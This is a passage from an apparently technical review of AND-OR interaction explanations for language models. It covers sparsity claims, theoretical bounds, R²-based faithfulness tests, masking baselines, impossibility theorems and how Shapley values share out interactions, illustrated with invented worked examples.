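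The joint search also means that pairing BERT-base with a different model can change its explanation, even though BERT-base and all its scores stay the same. That may be acceptable for finding patterns common to a task, but it is harder to defend if the aim is to explain why a particular model gave a particular answer.

### What the analyst decides

The choice of phrases can create or remove interactions before the search begins. In the invented scores for "never fails to impress", the AND effect of "never" and "fails" was 4. If we treat "never fails" as a single variable, the phrase alone scores 1, "impress" alone scores 2 and both together score 3, so the two variables don't interact. The model still reverses "fails" when it follows "never", but that effect is now inside one variable. An analyst who picks meaningful phrases by hand may therefore get a simpler explanation partly because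 some of the interactions are inside the phrases and are no longer counted.

Words that stay unmasked matter just as much, because they change the effects of other words. Li and Zhang list the rule that if a word i is always present, the AND effect of a set S becomes I(S) + I(S ∪ {i}). With "impress" present, the effect of "never" and "fails" was therefore 5 rather than 4.

If the analyst masks only some of the words in a prompt and keeps the rest fixed, each AND effect is a sum of effects from a full AND analysis of all the words. Each additional fixed word doubles the number of effects in the sum. In a 30-word prompt with 20 fixed words, each sum contains 2^20 effects, more than a million. The order of an interaction counts only the words the analyst varied, so an apparent interaction between two words may also depend on several others that were never masked.

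Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations cover only the selected variables. As a check, they analysed 15-token sentences with every token as a variable, which takes 32,768 masked states per sentence, and report that the salient interactions still fitted BERT's scores well. This tests the fit with more variables, but it doesn't show whether an analysis of only ten of those tokens would have found the same interactions. There are 3,003 ways to choose ten words from a sentence with 15 eligible ones.

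The baseline affects every score except that of the full prompt, which for ten words means 1,023 of the 1,024 scores. Researchers mostly choose it by convention. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, use average values for tables and most of their images, zeros for handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for three-dimensional shapes. Chen and colleagues' overlap test would also work for baselines. Researchers would extract the interactions twice with different baselines and count how many of the largest effects appear in both lists. The same test could compare different selections of words, using the words they share.

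Finally, the analyst sets the tolerance and decides which effects are large enough to report. In the same paper on symbolic concepts, Li and Zhang usually keep effects larger than 5% of the largest one. They also tested how the cutoff affects agreement between pairs of small networks trained on the same task, none of them language models. As they raised the cutoff for one network from 5% to 30%, a larger share of its remaining interactions also appeared in the other network. That share ranged from about 50% to 95%, while for randomly chosen interactions it was usually below 5%.

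## What does "sparse" mean, and why would a model's interactions be sparse?

Ten input variables have 2,046 possible AND and OR effects, which Zhang's group calls sparse because most are close to zero. "Sparse" can mean that few effects exceed a threshold, that a few effects can reproduce the scores to a given accuracy, or that each effect involves only a few words. The effects for a prompt can be sparse in one of these senses but not the others.

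For language models, Ren and colleagues count an effect as salient if it exceeds 5% of the largest effect in the same prompt. Suppose a prompt has one AND effect of 10 and forty of 0.4. The cutoff is 0.5, so only the effect of 10 is salient. The other forty still add 16 to the score of the full prompt, so an explanation that kept only the salient effect would miss more than half of the score.

Sparsity is also different from low order. If a score rises only when all ten words are present, it has a single AND effect, but that effect has order 10 and is hard to read. A score with an effect for every word, pair and triple of the ten words has 175 effects, even though none is above order 3. Low order still limits the number of effects, since ten words can have at most 55 AND effects of order 1 or 2.

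Most published counts are of effects above a threshold, which is easier to report but depends heavily on the threshold.

### How many salient effects do language models have?

In their August 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues analysed Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, several small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4. They used ten words or phrases from each of 100 sentences, which gives 2,048 candidate effects per sentence, including the empty sets. The average number of salient effects ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across all the networks they tested, which also included four image classifiers and a network for 3D shapes. In every language model, therefore, less than 4% of the candidates were salient on average.

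The interaction counts changed little with model size, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that sparsity is intrinsic to what networks learn. But the largest model compared had only 14 billion parameters, and the counts could also be similar because the same search produced them all.

In June 2026, Lou and colleagues gave a figure of 50 to 150 interactions per prompt. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) reports typically no more than about 50 per input, after pooling the effects from 100 inputs. These numbers look similar, but the studies count different things:

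| Study | Effects counted | Cutoff for a salient effect | Allowed adjustment to each score | Salient effects per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | AND only | 5% of the largest effect in the prompt | 4% of the prompt's score change | 29 to 51 (averages for three models) |
| Lou and colleagues | AND and OR | no number given | 1% of the prompt's score change | 50 to 150 |
| Zhang and colleagues | AND and OR | 2% of the average score change | 2% of the average score change | 10 to 79 (averages, all networks) |

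The "score change" is the difference between the scores for the full prompt and the fully masked prompt. A larger allowed adjustment lets the search remove more effects. Including OR effects doubles the number of candidates, but one OR effect can replace many AND effects, so including them could raise or lower the count.

Changing the cutoff alone can double the number of effects counted. Suppose each effect in a ranked list is 5% smaller than the one before it. A cutoff at 10% of the largest effect keeps 45 effects, a cutoff at 5% keeps 59, and a cutoff at 1% keeps 90. Ren and colleagues use 5% for language models but 10% for a small network trained on tabular data, and report both in the same comparison.

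They argue that the exact cutoff matters little. Calculating an effect means adding and subtracting up to 1,024 scores, so a tiny but nonzero result would be a coincidence, and most effects below the cutoff should really be zero. But they also report that the effects below the cutoff shrink roughly exponentially. This is a smooth decline with no gap between real effects and zeros, so the number of effects counted depends on where the cutoff falls.

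### A proof based on average scores

Ren and colleagues try to explain why a trained network would have few salient AND effects. They write ū(m) for the average of v(x_S) − v(x_∅) over all masked prompts that keep exactly m words. Their proof makes three assumptions:

- No AND effect has an order above some number M, which is smaller than n.
- The average score never falls as the number of words grows. They call this monotonicity.
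- The average score doesn't collapse when words are masked. For some positive constant p and any m' ≤ m, ū(m') ≥ (m'/m)^p ū(m).

If p is 1, half of the words must retain at least half of the average score. If p is 2, they must retain at least a quarter.

The proof starts by connecting these averages to the effects. Let A(k) be the sum of all effects of order k. A random selection of m words includes a particular set of k words with probability C(m, k) / C(n, k), so

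ū(m) = Σ_{k=1}^{M} [C(m, k) / C(n, k)] A(k)

In the invented scores for "never fails to impress", the single-word effects add up to −1 and the pair effects add up to 3. When two of the three words are kept, the formula gives (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(3) = 1/3, which matches the average of the three pair scores, 1, 0 and 0. The proof doesn't cover this example, because the average score falls from 0 with no words to −1/3 with one word, which violates the monotonicity assumption.

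Monotonicity keeps every average at or above zero. Setting m' = 1 in the third assumption gives an upper limit, ū(m) ≤ m^p ū(1). With ten words and p = 1.5, the full prompt can raise the score above the background by at most about 32 times as much as a single word does on average. The weighted sums of the A(k) must stay within these limits. From this, Ren and colleagues derive that each A(k) is at most on the order of n^(p+δ) times ū(1), where δ is a correction that depends on the effects themselves.

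This limits the sum of the effects at each order, but not how many there are. Two pairs with effects of 50 and −50 add nothing to the sum. To get from the sum to a count, we need to know how much of the total effect survives cancellation:

η(k) = Σ_{|S|=k} I(S) / Σ_{|S|=k} |I(S)|

The pair effects in the review phrase were 4, −1 and 0, so η(2) is 3/5, or 0.6. If R(k) effects of order k have a size of at least τ, their absolute values add up to at least τ R(k). Therefore

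R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ |η(k)|)

If η(k) is close to zero, this bound allows a very large number of salient effects, and none of the three assumptions rules that out. We also need every effect of order k to calculate η(k), and once we have them we could just count the salient ones. So the bound can help explain sparsity, but we still have to measure it.

Ren and colleagues tested the argument on three language models that are now old, using the first 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, ten words per sentence and M = 9:

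| Model | Prompts with monotonic averages | Average number of salient AND effects | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 184 |

The value of p ranged from about 0.9 to 1.5. The bounds were roughly six to seven times the real counts but well below the 1,024 candidates.

The prompts without monotonic averages had more salient effects, with averages of 43, 80 and 66 for the three models. Monotonicity is therefore associated with sparsity in these models, but the interactions were still fairly sparse for the non-monotonic prompts. The proportion of monotonic prompts may be too high because Ren and colleagues dropped every sentence for which the full prompt scored less than a set amount above the fully masked one. A prompt whose score barely rises overall is more likely to have a dip in its score as tokens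 are unmasked.

### Ten effects or 977

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes the three assumptions as sufficient conditions for sparse AND interactions. We can check this with an invented prompt of ten words whose score depends only on how many words are present:

| Words kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
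| Score | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 7 | 7.8 | 9 | 9.8 |

The score rises at every step, and p = 1.33 satisfies the third assumption. The AND effect of order 10 is exactly zero, so M = 9, as in the experiments. All effects of the same order are equal, so they don't cancel each other.

Yet 977 of the 1,023 AND effects exceed 5% of the largest one. Each effect of order 8 is 12.6, more than the full prompt's score. This is consistent with the theorem because δ is about 1.8 here, which makes the bound too loose to exclude any of these effects. The three assumptions therefore don't guarantee sparsity unless δ is also small.

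The scores zigzag slightly around a straight line, and the AND formula amplifies the zigzag in the same way as it amplifies noise. Ten single-word effects of 0.98 reproduce every score to within 0.18, which is less than 2% of the full score (0.196). So the same prompt has 977 salient effects if the match must be exact and ten if it may be off by 2% of the full score, which is why a claim of sparsity has to include a tolerance. I find the description with ten effects more sensible, since the score is very nearly a sum of ten equal contributions.

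### The 2026 bound

Zhang and colleagues build a tolerance into their newer bound, which also covers OR effects and no longer needs a maximum order. They keep monotonicity and replace the limit on how far the score falls under masking with a smoothness condition. If v̄(k) is the average score with k words kept, then

|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

The expression inside the bars is the gain from adding one more word minus the gain from the previous word. The constant C limits how abruptly that gain can change. Zhang and colleagues put all prompts on the same scale by setting the fully masked score to 0 and keeping the full score below 1.

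In this paper, M is no longer the maximum order. It is the smallest value of

Σ_k |A_and(k)| + |A_or(k)|

that reproduces every average score to within the tolerance ε. The cancellation ratio η now covers all orders and both kinds of interaction. It divides the sum above by the total absolute size of all the individual effects.

If the sums at each order are as small as M allows, the absolute sizes of the individual effects add up to M/η. Each salient effect is larger than ε, so there are at most M/(ηε) of them.

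For a score that rises in equal steps to 1, M is about 1. If ε is 0.02, the average η of 0.376 that Zhang and colleagues measured on language models gives a bound of about 133 effects. At η = 0.1 the bound is 500, and at η = 0.02 it is 2,500, more than the number of candidates. They report that η was above 0.1 for over 96.6% of language-model samples. Image classifiers had a lower average η of 0.247.

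Zhang and colleagues obtained their figures for M by random sampling and measured η on real models. They did not derive M or the distribution of η from a theorem about all networks. For each choice of n, C and ε, they drew 10,000 random sequences of average scores that meet the two conditions, calculated M for each, and reported the 95th percentile. One sampled sequence in twenty therefore has a larger M than the reported figure, and real models may produce quite different sequences.

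The dependence on η matters because the two conditions use only average scores. Suppose we shuffle the scores among all the masked prompts that keep five words, then do the same for every other number of words. The averages stay the same, and so do monotonicity, smoothness and M, but the scores are no longer related to which particular words are present.

Shuffling does change η. For example, suppose the averages rise evenly from 0 to 10, and scores for the same number of words vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. After shuffling, that variation behaves like independent noise, which the AND formula amplifies. For AND effects alone, η would be roughly 0.002, and the bound would rule nothing out. The conditions explain why the sums of effects at each order stay small, but not why a language model should have few effects within an order, which is most of what needs explaining.

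Lou and colleagues use a different cancellation ratio. They add up the effects of all orders before taking the absolute value, so effects of one order can cancel those of another. If the single-word effects add up to 10 and the pair effects to −10, their ratio is 0. For the same prompt, Zhang and colleagues' η would be 1 if all the effects within each order had the same sign.

### When the effects are not sparse

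The earlier parity example is the clearest case where the interactions are not sparse. The score was +1 for an odd number of words and −1 for an even number, and 386 of the 1,023 AND effects exceed 5% of the largest. The OR formula gives effects of the same sizes.

Parity breaks the assumptions of both bounds. The average score goes up and down as words are added, so it isn't monotonic, and each change reverses the one before, so it isn't smooth unless C is large. No value of p satisfies Ren and colleagues' third assumption either. They trained a small network to judge whether a ten-digit binary sequence contains an odd number of ones. It reached 100% accuracy on its 1,000 training sequences, and p was about 9.9 to 19.7. At p = 10, the assumption only requires the average score with half of the digits to be at least about a thousandth of the score with all of them.

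Ren and colleagues argue that parity isn't typical of classification tasks. That seems reasonable for parity among ten words, since few sentences reverse their meaning with every additional word. Language contains cases of parity among a few words, such as double negation, but parity among three words takes only seven AND effects.

The difficulty with parity comes from the choice of AND and OR as building blocks. A Fourier transform on subsets uses different ones. For each set S, it has a function

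χ_S(T) = (−1)^{|S∩T|}

This equals +1 if the masked prompt x_T keeps an even number of the words in S, and −1 if it keeps an odd number. We can write any table of scores as a weighted sum of these functions:

v(x_T) = Σ_S F(S) χ_S(T), where F(S) = (1/2^n) Σ_T v(x_T) χ_S(T)

The parity score equals −χ_N(T), so parity over ten words takes only one Fourier term, with coefficient F(N) = −1. All the other coefficients are zero. If a set S leaves out a word i, we can pair each masked prompt without i with the same prompt with i added. Adding i flips the sign of the parity score but leaves χ_S unchanged, so their terms cancel in the formula for F(S).

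The Fourier basis does badly elsewhere. If the score is 1 when all ten words are present and 0 otherwise, every Fourier coefficient has size 1/1,024 and none is zero. The number of terms for an exact description, leaving out the constant, depends on both the score and the basis:

| Score over ten words | AND effects | OR effects | Fourier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number present | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 |
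| All ten present | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| At least one present | 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |
| Each word adds 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

It makes little sense to call a model's behaviour sparse without naming the basis. The Berkeley group uses Fourier terms to search long prompts, and its counts of these terms are not comparable with counts of AND and OR effects. But the highest order needed for an exact description is the same in all three bases. An AND or OR relation among k words becomes a sum of Fourier terms of order k or less. If a score depends only on relations among two or three words, it can be described that way in any of them.

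Ren and colleagues list periodic functions, such as the sine of the sum of the inputs, among those whose interactions may not be sparse, along with random noise and large OR relations described only by AND effects. For periodic functions, sparsity depends largely on how fast the function oscillates. If each word adds 1 to the sum, the AND effects of order k can be as large as about 0.96^k, so they hardly shrink as the order grows. If each word adds only 0.1, the limit is about 0.1^k. Ten words then cover less than a sixth of a full cycle, where the sine is close to a straight line, so single-word effects account for most of the output.

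### Does the search create the sparsity?

The search is designed to favour short lists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat whether the results are sparse in practice as an empirical question.

Part of the sparsity comes from the search. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, its explanations were sparser than plain AND effects, with each plain effect counted twice so that both methods had the same number of effects. The search also raises η because it reduces the total absolute size of the effects, which is the denominator of η. The measured values of η therefore depend partly on the method, and so does any bound that uses them.

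But the search can't find a short list for large random scores. Ren and colleagues used only AND effects, so there was no split to choose, and the search could only adjust each score by up to 4% of the prompt's score change. They still found just 29 to 51 salient effects on average.

Even if each adjustment is limited to 4%, the adjustments add up at high orders and could change an effect of order 10 by up to 41 times the score change of the prompt. Finding that few low-order effects are salient is therefore stronger evidence about the model than finding that high-order effects are close to zero.

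Random scores are also too easy a comparison. Any function that changes gradually as words are masked will have a shorter description than random numbers, whether or not it has learned anything about language. A better control would be to run the same search on an untrained network with the same architecture. If that network also had about 50 salient effects per prompt, we could infer little from sparsity about what training had produced.

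Another control would be to shuffle the scores among masked prompts with the same number of words, as in the example above. This would keep the averages that the theory relies on but remove everything specific to the words. If the count rose sharply, we could conclude that the original sparsity depended on how the model used particular words. The main experiments of Ren and colleagues, Lou and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues include neither control. A third check would be to run the search on the parity network, since we know that an exact AND description of parity isn't sparse.

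The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained an image classifier, VGG-16, from scratch and used the same method to extract its interactions at different stages of training. Early in training, the medium- and high-order effects became weaker and the low-order effects became stronger. Later, as the network began to overfit, the medium- and high-order effects grew again.

The distribution across orders changed from stage to stage, which suggests that it depends at least partly on what the network has learned. The search alone should have given much the same distribution at every stage. However, Zhang and colleagues scaled the effects at each stage by their average strength, so the experiment shows how strength shifts between orders but not how many effects are salient. It also used an image classifier, and a language model could behave differently.

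## What does "faithful" mean, and how strong is the evidence?

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the model, but researchers use the word for at least four different claims:

- The effects add up to the score of the full prompt.
- The surrogate, which is the sum of the chosen effects, reproduces the scores of the masked prompts.
- The surrogate predicts the scores of masked prompts that played no part in building it.
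- The interactions describe how the model computes the score internally.

The weakest of these tests is whether the effects add up to the score of the full prompt. The phrase "never fails to impress" had an invented score of 3, so an explanation with a single effect of 3 for all three words together passes. But that explanation implies a score of 0 for "impress" alone, and its score in the table was 2. Most of the published evidence concerns a stricter test, which is whether the effects reproduce the scores of masked prompts.

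### Measuring the fit

Researchers usually measure the fit with R², the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ_T (h(x_T) − v(x_T))² / Σ_T (v(x_T) − v̄)²

Here h(x_T) is the surrogate's score for a masked prompt, v(x_T) is the model's score, and v̄ is the model's average score over all the masked prompts. An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches the model's scores exactly, 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means it does worse.

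Suppose we explain "never fails to impress" with only its three largest effects: 4 for "never" and "fails" together, −2 for "fails" and 2 for "impress".

| Words kept | Score (invented) | Surrogate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| never | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| fails | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| impress | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| never, fails | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| never, impress | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| fails, impress | 0 | 0 | 0 |
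| never, fails, impress | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The squared errors add up to 7. The scores average 0.375, and their squared distances from that average add up to 17.875, so R² is 1 − 7/17.875, or about 0.61.

This surrogate's predictions are too high by 0.625 on average. Subtracting 0.625 from each one lowers the squared errors to 3.875 and raises R² to 0.78. Adding such a constant, as Zhang and colleagues do, improves the overall fit but can make individual predictions worse. Here, the surrogate now predicts −0.625 for the fully masked prompt instead of the correct 0.

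### The 0.997 result

In their August 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues kept the 100 largest effects for each input, added the constant, and compared the result with the model's scores on all the masked states. R² was 0.997 ± 0.002 across the models, so the typical error was about 5.5% of the standard deviation of the scores.

Random scores would not give this result. If the 1,024 scores were independent random numbers, the 100 largest of their 1,023 Fourier terms would typically give an R² of about 0.43. The comparison is rough because AND and OR effects differ from Fourier terms, but the gap is very large.

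A surrogate can reach a high R² without any interactions. For one of the invented ten-word prompts, the score rose from 0 to 9.8 in almost a straight line as words were added. Giving each word an effect of 0.98 reproduces the prompt's 1,024 scores with an R² of 0.997. To see what interactions contribute, we would need to compare the reported R² with that of the best surrogate that uses only single-word effects on the same prompts.

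Zhang and colleagues also calculate a combined R² for many inputs by adding up all their squared errors before dividing. Inputs with widely varying scores dominate the result. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 5 for one input and 0.5 for another. If the surrogate fits the first perfectly but has an R² of only 0.7 on the second, the combined R² is still 0.997.

The full prompt, the one we want to explain, is only one of the 1,024 masked states that count toward R². In the worst case, where all the error falls on that state, its predicted score could be wrong by about 1.75 standard deviations even with an R² of 0.997. Dropping small effects can also cause the largest error on the full prompt, because it triggers all 1,023 possible AND effects, while a prompt that keeps five of the ten words triggers only 31. I would therefore want the error on the full prompt reported separately.

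*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* divides each prompt's error by that prompt's score change, which avoids the problem of combining very different prompts. Across four model-dataset pairs, with models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, it finds that the errors cluster closely around zero.

### Fitting is easier than predicting

All these tests compare the surrogate with scores that the search has already used. Zhang and colleagues' tolerance already limits every error to 2% of the average score change. If a prompt has an average score change and ten words contribute equally to it, that limit alone guarantees an R² of at least 0.984 for the complete list of effects. The R² of 0.997 also shows that the 100 largest effects preserve nearly all of this fit.

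The result therefore measures compression. The search turns 1,024 known scores into 100 effects and a constant, and those scores already cover every masked state of the ten words. Lou and colleagues stress that a few interactions can match the model on "exponentially many samples", but this doesn't test generalisation, because the search first needs the model's score on every one of those samples.

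Hiding one score shows the difference. Suppose we know the first seven scores for "never fails to impress" but not the score of the full phrase. The known scores determine every effect except the triple's. A search for the smallest total effect sets that one to zero, so the surrogate predicts 2 for the full phrase, but the actual score was 3.

If we do the same with the digits of π, the first seven digits predict 13 for the eighth, but the actual digit is 6. The complete decomposition fitted both lists perfectly, yet the prediction for the eighth value is off by 1 for the phrase and by 7 for the digits. One hidden score is weak evidence, but testing many would help distinguish a real pattern from a list of unrelated numbers.

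Kang and colleagues test prediction by building the surrogate from one selection of masks, then calculating R² on 10,000 random test masks for each prompt. Testing on a sample is natural for long prompts, which have too many masked states to run them all. SPEX reconstructed the outputs for long prompts up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each input separately.

The same test is possible with ten words. Zhang and colleagues' search treats each masked state as a separate constraint, so researchers could leave out 200 of the 1,024 states, run the search on the rest, and check how well the result predicts the 200 left out.

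Kang and colleagues also use the surrogate to find the r words whose removal should change the score most. They then remove those words and measure how much the model's output changes. In the example above, the three-effect surrogate predicts that removing "never" would lower the score by 4, while removing either of the other words would lower it by 2. Removing "never" actually lowers the score from 3 to 0, and removing any other single word would not lower it further, so a surrogate with an R² of only 0.61 can still identify the right word.

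The tests of AND-OR interactions described here all come from Zhang's group. The Berkeley results are independent evidence that a few interactions can predict a language model's output, but they use Fourier terms, so they do not confirm any particular list of AND and OR effects. Kang and colleagues also report that their earlier algorithm for efficiently finding AND effects fails in practice because it amplifies noise.

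### What do the masked prompts look like?

Testing a surrogate on random masks, even if it predicts them well, mostly measures how the model handles badly damaged text, because random masks usually remove about half the words. If every subset of a ten-word prompt is equally likely, about two thirds of the masked prompts keep four to six words, and only 5.5% keep eight or more. With 100 words, about 99.8% keep between 35 and 65.

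Masking damages a text less when only some of its words can be masked. Chen and colleagues treat ten words as variables in passages of about 30 words, so on average five of the 30 are missing. When every word of a film review is a variable, half of the review is missing on average.

The problem is greatest for AND effects among few words, which are the easiest to read. In a ten-word prompt, an AND effect between two words is calculated from four scores, all for prompts with at least eight words masked. The full prompt's score is used only in the AND effect among all ten words. An OR effect between two words, by contrast, depends on prompts with at most two words masked.

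Critics object that these masked prompts are out of distribution, meaning unlike the text the model was trained on. The score of "Her ___ never ___ to ___" may reflect the effect of the gaps rather than how the model processes ordinary English. *LIME-LLM* (2026) argues that such "broken" text makes individual words' importance scores unstable and misleading. It uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent text, and reports more stable and plausible explanations than with random masking.

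Filling the gaps with a language model also makes the score harder to interpret. In "Her acting never ___ to impress", the most natural word for the gap is "fails". If the model puts it back, the score hardly changes and "fails" seems not to matter. If the model must choose a different word, such as "manages", the score reflects the new word as well as the absence of the old one. Fluent replacements measure the effect of alternative wordings, which is useful but different from the effect of a word's absence.

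### Can a model recognise a missing word?

Much depends on whether the model has learned to treat a masked token as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a diffusion language model, which learns this because it is trained to fill in masked tokens. The paper points out that autoregressive models, which predict one token after another, never learned to read zero embeddings or padding tokens as missing information.

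This weakens Qin and colleagues' case for mask tokens, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) repeats almost word for word. Their argument is convincing for a model trained with masks, but much less so for the autoregressive Llama and Qwen models they study.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) offer the most developed reply to the objection in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. They argue that a baseline's suitability depends on whether masking a variable removes its existing interactions without creating new ones. They reject judging a baseline by how natural it looks to us, because an odd-looking input may have little effect on a particular network.

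They show how a poor baseline creates interactions with the function

f = w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3)

at x_p = 3 and x_q = 4, where the output is w. If the baselines are 2 and 3, masking either variable makes the whole product zero. If both baselines are 1, masking leaves part of the product behind:

| | Baselines 2 and 3 | Baselines 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 2w |
| Effect of p | 0 | −4w |
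| Effect of q | 0 | −3w |
| Effect of p and q together | w | 6w |

Both columns add up to w and reproduce all four masked states exactly. R² is 1 in each case, so we can't use it to judge which baseline is better. Ren, Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a product of this form, m unsuitable baselines can turn one interaction into as many as 2^m.

They therefore train the baselines to produce as few salient interactions as possible. As a test, they masked random patches of 20 images from each of two datasets and added up the sizes of all the interactions in the masked images. They then subtracted the total for white noise and divided by the total for the original images. Lower values are better:

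| Baseline | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values likely given the visible parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

With a zero baseline, the masked digits contained more interaction strength than the original images. The learned baselines did best on both datasets, which we would partly expect because they were trained to reduce interactions.

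On 100 artificial functions with known baselines, the method found the correct baseline value for about 98% of the variables. But the baseline counted as correct was the one that gave the simplest explanation, so the experiment shows that the method can find that baseline, not that real networks work in the simplest way. The reported experiments used images, tables and artificial functions, so they don't show how well the method would work on a language model.

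Learned baselines also weaken the evidence for sparsity. If researchers choose the baseline that produces the fewest salient interactions, they can't treat the small number as independent evidence about the model.

### A match in behaviour does not reveal the mechanism

Two programs can give the same scores in different ways. For example, the complaint about terrible service and awful food scored 2 if either "terrible" or "awful" was present. One program could add 2 if at least one of the words appears. Another could add 2 for each word and then subtract 2 if both appear. Their scores are identical on every masked prompt, so we can't determine from the scores which program produced them.

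For language models too, the search uses only the model's scores, so two networks with the same scores on every masked state get the same explanation, even if they compute those scores differently.

Interactions can also miss a mechanism that we already know. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) considers a function that contains the term

ReLU(x_1 + x_3 + 1)

ReLU, a common component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose x_1 and x_3 are both 1, so the term equals 3. With baselines of 0, the pair effect is 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0, so the two inputs seem to act independently. With baselines of −2, the pair effect is 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3, so the whole term appears as an interaction. The paper shows that no choice of baselines makes the pair effect equal this term for all input values.

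Lou and colleagues in Zhang's group nevertheless describe interactions as "primitive inference patterns", meaning the basic units of a model's reasoning. They say that such patterns should explain the score accurately, be interpretable to people, and be few in number. They also say that AND-OR interactions meet all three conditions. But a description of the scores could meet all three without corresponding to any separate step in the network.

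Zhang and colleagues say that the network as a whole encodes interactions, and accept that they are not located in particular neurons or circuits. They argue that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons because the same ones appear in different models. This agreement makes a pattern less likely to be an accident of one network. But models that learn from similar text may respond to masked prompts in similar ways even if they compute their answers differently, so the agreement is still evidence about behaviour.

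In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues concede that AND-OR interactions are not the only way to represent what a network does, and that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function the ANN models". They describe their method as projecting the network's real inference patterns onto a space of interactions. That description is easier to defend than the claim that interactions are the basic units of reasoning, since a projection can be accurate and useful without showing how the network works.

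Evidence about the mechanism would have to come from inside the network. For example, researchers could find the components that seem to combine "never" and "fails", disable them, and check whether the pair effect disappears while the other effects stay the same.

### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

Several papers prove general limits on explanations that give each input a single score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity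 to each input along a path from the baseline.

Suppose a model has a single input and outputs 0 at the baseline and 5 at the actual input. Completeness requires that input's score to be 5, whether the output would rise or fall if we increased the input slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, a user who sees only these scores can in the worst case do no better than random guessing at telling such cases apart.

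A complete list of interactions can still answer questions about masking despite this theorem. The list contains the score of every masked state, so we can see exactly how masking "never" changes the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on the question of interest, which is close to what the extraction does.

The concerns of Bilodeau and colleagues do apply once we ask about anything other than masking. Suppose we replace "awful" with "bland". None of the masked states contains "bland", so two models could give the same outputs on all of them and still give different outputs for the new word. They also warn that an explanation can depend on how the model behaves at a baseline far from the actual input. This applies equally to interactions and single scores.

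*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is how to rank strongly correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in a lending model. Retraining the model with a different random seed may change which feature it relies on more. If so, the ranking must also change between training runs, unless it misrepresents some of the models or declares a tie.

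This theorem doesn't count against an explanation of one prompt and one trained model, because such an explanation need not hold after retraining. The result matters more if someone takes one model's interactions as evidence of what any model would learn from the same data. Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe the earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues when they write that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". SHAP satisfies both, and the theorem limits how much a user can infer from the scores.

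*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for groups of features can represent some very simple functions that scores for individual features cannot, even with only one group of correlated features. This supports using interactions, such as giving "never" and "fails" a joint score. But the proof shows only that suitable groups exist, not that a particular search has found them or used a good baseline and a good split between AND and OR.

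## How does this compare with giving each token one score?

Attribution methods give each input variable one importance score, so a ten-word prompt gets ten numbers instead of up to 1,023 AND effects. The best known of these scores, the Shapley value, is the sum of a variable's shares of the AND effects, so we can work out exactly what information the ten numbers leave out.

### How Shapley values share out interactions

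Suppose we mask every word of a prompt, then restore the words one at a time in a random order. Each word changes the score when it arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ_{S⊆N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(x_{S∪{i}}) − v(x_S)]

The fraction is the probability that the words in S, and no others, arrive before word i.

For "never fails to impress", the three words can be added in six orders. "Never" changes the invented score by −1 in the two orders where it comes first and by 3 in the two where it comes last. It changes the score by 3 when it follows only "fails" and by −2 when it follows only "impress". The average is (−1 − 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 − 2)/6, or 0.83. The same calculation gives 0.33 for "fails" and 1.83 for "impress", and the three values add up to 3, the score of the whole phrase.

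The AND effects give the same answer with less work. An AND effect enters the score when the last word in its set arrives. In a random order, every word in the set is equally likely to be last, so on average each one gets an equal share:

φ(i) = Σ_{S∋i} I(S) / |S|

For "never", this is −1 + 4/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83. In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) credit Harsanyi with the proof and build a neural network around the rule. Each internal unit of their network represents one AND relation, so a single run produces both a prediction and the exact Shapley values. An ordinary language model has no such units, and computing its exact Shapley values generally requires all 2^n masked states.

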